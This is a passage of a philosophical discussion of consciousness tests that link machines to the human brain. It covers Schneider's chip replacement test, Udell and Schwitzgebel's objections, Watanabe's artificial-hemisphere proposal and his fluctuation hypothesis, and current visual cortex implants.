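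In a 2016 reply, Schneider addresses Schwitzgebel's related worry that someone could design a chip to make patients falsely believe they were conscious of something. She calls this a "sham qualia chip" and agrees that it is possible. But she thinks that systematically fooling people about their visual experience would be a major undertaking, and that researchers would first look for a genuine substitute. Since making a sham chip would take deliberate effort, she argues, we would hopefully know that it was a sham.

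Schwitzgebel wasn't sure that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. In the 2021 paper, he and Udell set deliberate deception aside, because they think an honest engineer could produce the same result. If an engineer replaces the tissue that supports your feeling of thirst with a chip that sends out the usual signals, you will sincerely judge that you are still thirsty, even if silicon can't support the feeling. Schneider's reply therefore addresses only the worry about fraud.

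Udell and Schwitzgebel still see some value in the test. If engineers replaced a whole brain at once, they might produce a machine with the right outward behaviour but a very different internal structure, such as far fewer feedback loops. Replacing the brain in small pieces would make this less likely, because every chip would have to work with its neighbours. Someone who already believed that the brain's internal structure was enough for consciousness could use the test to check that this structure had survived.

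### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, also wants to test a machine for consciousness by connecting it to a person's brain. In an interview with Tada (2022), he says that we have to connect the machine to ourselves and "see". He says we can't test it by watching from outside, because something could behave just as we do and have no experience.

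Watanabe's proposal relies on the fact that each brain hemisphere handles the opposite half of what we see. Roger Sperry studied split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, and found evidence that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. Watanabe assumes that ordinary brains have a similar "master-master" arrangement, in which neither hemisphere is in charge of visual consciousness. On this view, each produces the experience of its own half of the scene, and the two halves somehow join.

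OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the abstract of a lecture by Watanabe, describes the test: surgeons replace one of your hemispheres with a mechanical one, and you check whether you see the left and right halves of your visual field as a unified whole. Watanabe concludes that if you do, the machine is conscious and its consciousness has joined yours. Your remaining hemisphere couldn't have produced the other half of the scene, because it never processed that half.

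This has one advantage over the chip test. The judge is a complete biological hemisphere, which even someone suspicious of silicon would normally trust.

The problem of exact and inexact chips also applies to this test, though. Suppose the left hemisphere remains and does all the talking. If the machine sends it exactly the signals that the right hemisphere would have sent, the left hemisphere will do what it would have done before, and the person will say that the scene looks whole, even if the machine experiences nothing. If the machine sends different signals and the person reports a gap, we again can't tell whether the machine lacks experience or is just sending the wrong signals.

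In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, Watanabe (2014) also makes a bolder prediction, which would avoid the problem if it came true. The prediction is that if the machine is conscious, the person should sometimes be able to tell two objects apart by how they look, although the signals crossing the link don't distinguish them.

Suppose a link can carry only two messages, "warm" and "cool". The machine's half of the scene contains either a red disc or an orange one, and the link carries "warm" for both. If the left hemisphere still named the correct colour in 100 blind trials, it couldn't be relying on the link. Watanabe accepts that such a result would clearly violate the laws of physics.

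Such a result would be much more informative than "still red", because hardly anyone would expect it. We would first have to rule out other ways the information could reach the left hemisphere. For example, the machine might move the eyes slightly differently for red and orange, and the left hemisphere might pick up on this. We would also have to know that the left hemisphere was choosing the words, because if the machine controlled speech, it could name the colours as any computer with a camera can.

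Watanabe thinks something like this probably happens in ordinary brains already, because we see a unified scene and can report it even though the hemispheres don't exchange all their visual information. This is weak evidence, because a hemisphere can judge that a scene is complete without having all its detail, just as many people in Cohen's virtual-reality study didn't notice that their surroundings had turned grey.

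To explain how the hemispheres could share an experience without sharing the information, Watanabe divides neural activity into an average level and the fluctuations around it. He suggests that the average supplies the content of consciousness and that the fluctuations are consciousness itself. The fluctuations are chaotic, so a tiny change in one place affects the whole system, but nobody could trace the effects back to that change.

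He proposes to test this on animals by cutting the connections between their hemispheres and installing an artificial link that can filter out the fluctuations. If an animal could match objects on its left and right with the full link but not with the filtered one, he would count that as strong support for his hypothesis. But the filter would change the signals each hemisphere received, so the animal might fail because it had lost a useful signal, even if that signal had nothing to do with consciousness.

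A University of Tokyo page on Watanabe's research describes the hardware he would need for the full test. Surgeons would cut the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres and insert a flat, double-sided array of electrodes, coated with living tissue for the cut fibres to grow onto. Watanabe told Tada that he hoped to have such an interface within 20 years and intended to try it on himself after experiments on animals. In 2022, Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* described his work as still theoretical. In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) still argues for testing artificial consciousness by connecting it to our own brains.

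### Implants in use now

Existing brain implants do much less than any of these experiments require. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the occipital cortex through implanted electrodes. Similar work on monkeys has produced more detailed visual experiences.

The patient's implant replaces some of the input that would normally come from the eyes by stimulating the visual cortex, where the patient's own neurons respond. An isomorph of even a small patch of that cortex would have to do everything the patch's neurons do, including changing with use. Electrodes that produce simple visual experiences do far less, and Klatzmann and Doerig themselves call the case rudimentary.

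They still argue that anyone with a Type A theory would always have to wonder whether the patient was seeing anything or only saying so. That seems too strong for this patient. Someone who thinks that only biological tissue can produce experience can say that the patient's neurons are producing it and the electrodes are only triggering them. The doubt would be much harder to avoid if a device took over the neurons' work. Klatzmann and Doerig think this may become possible fairly soon for more important parts of the brain's processing.
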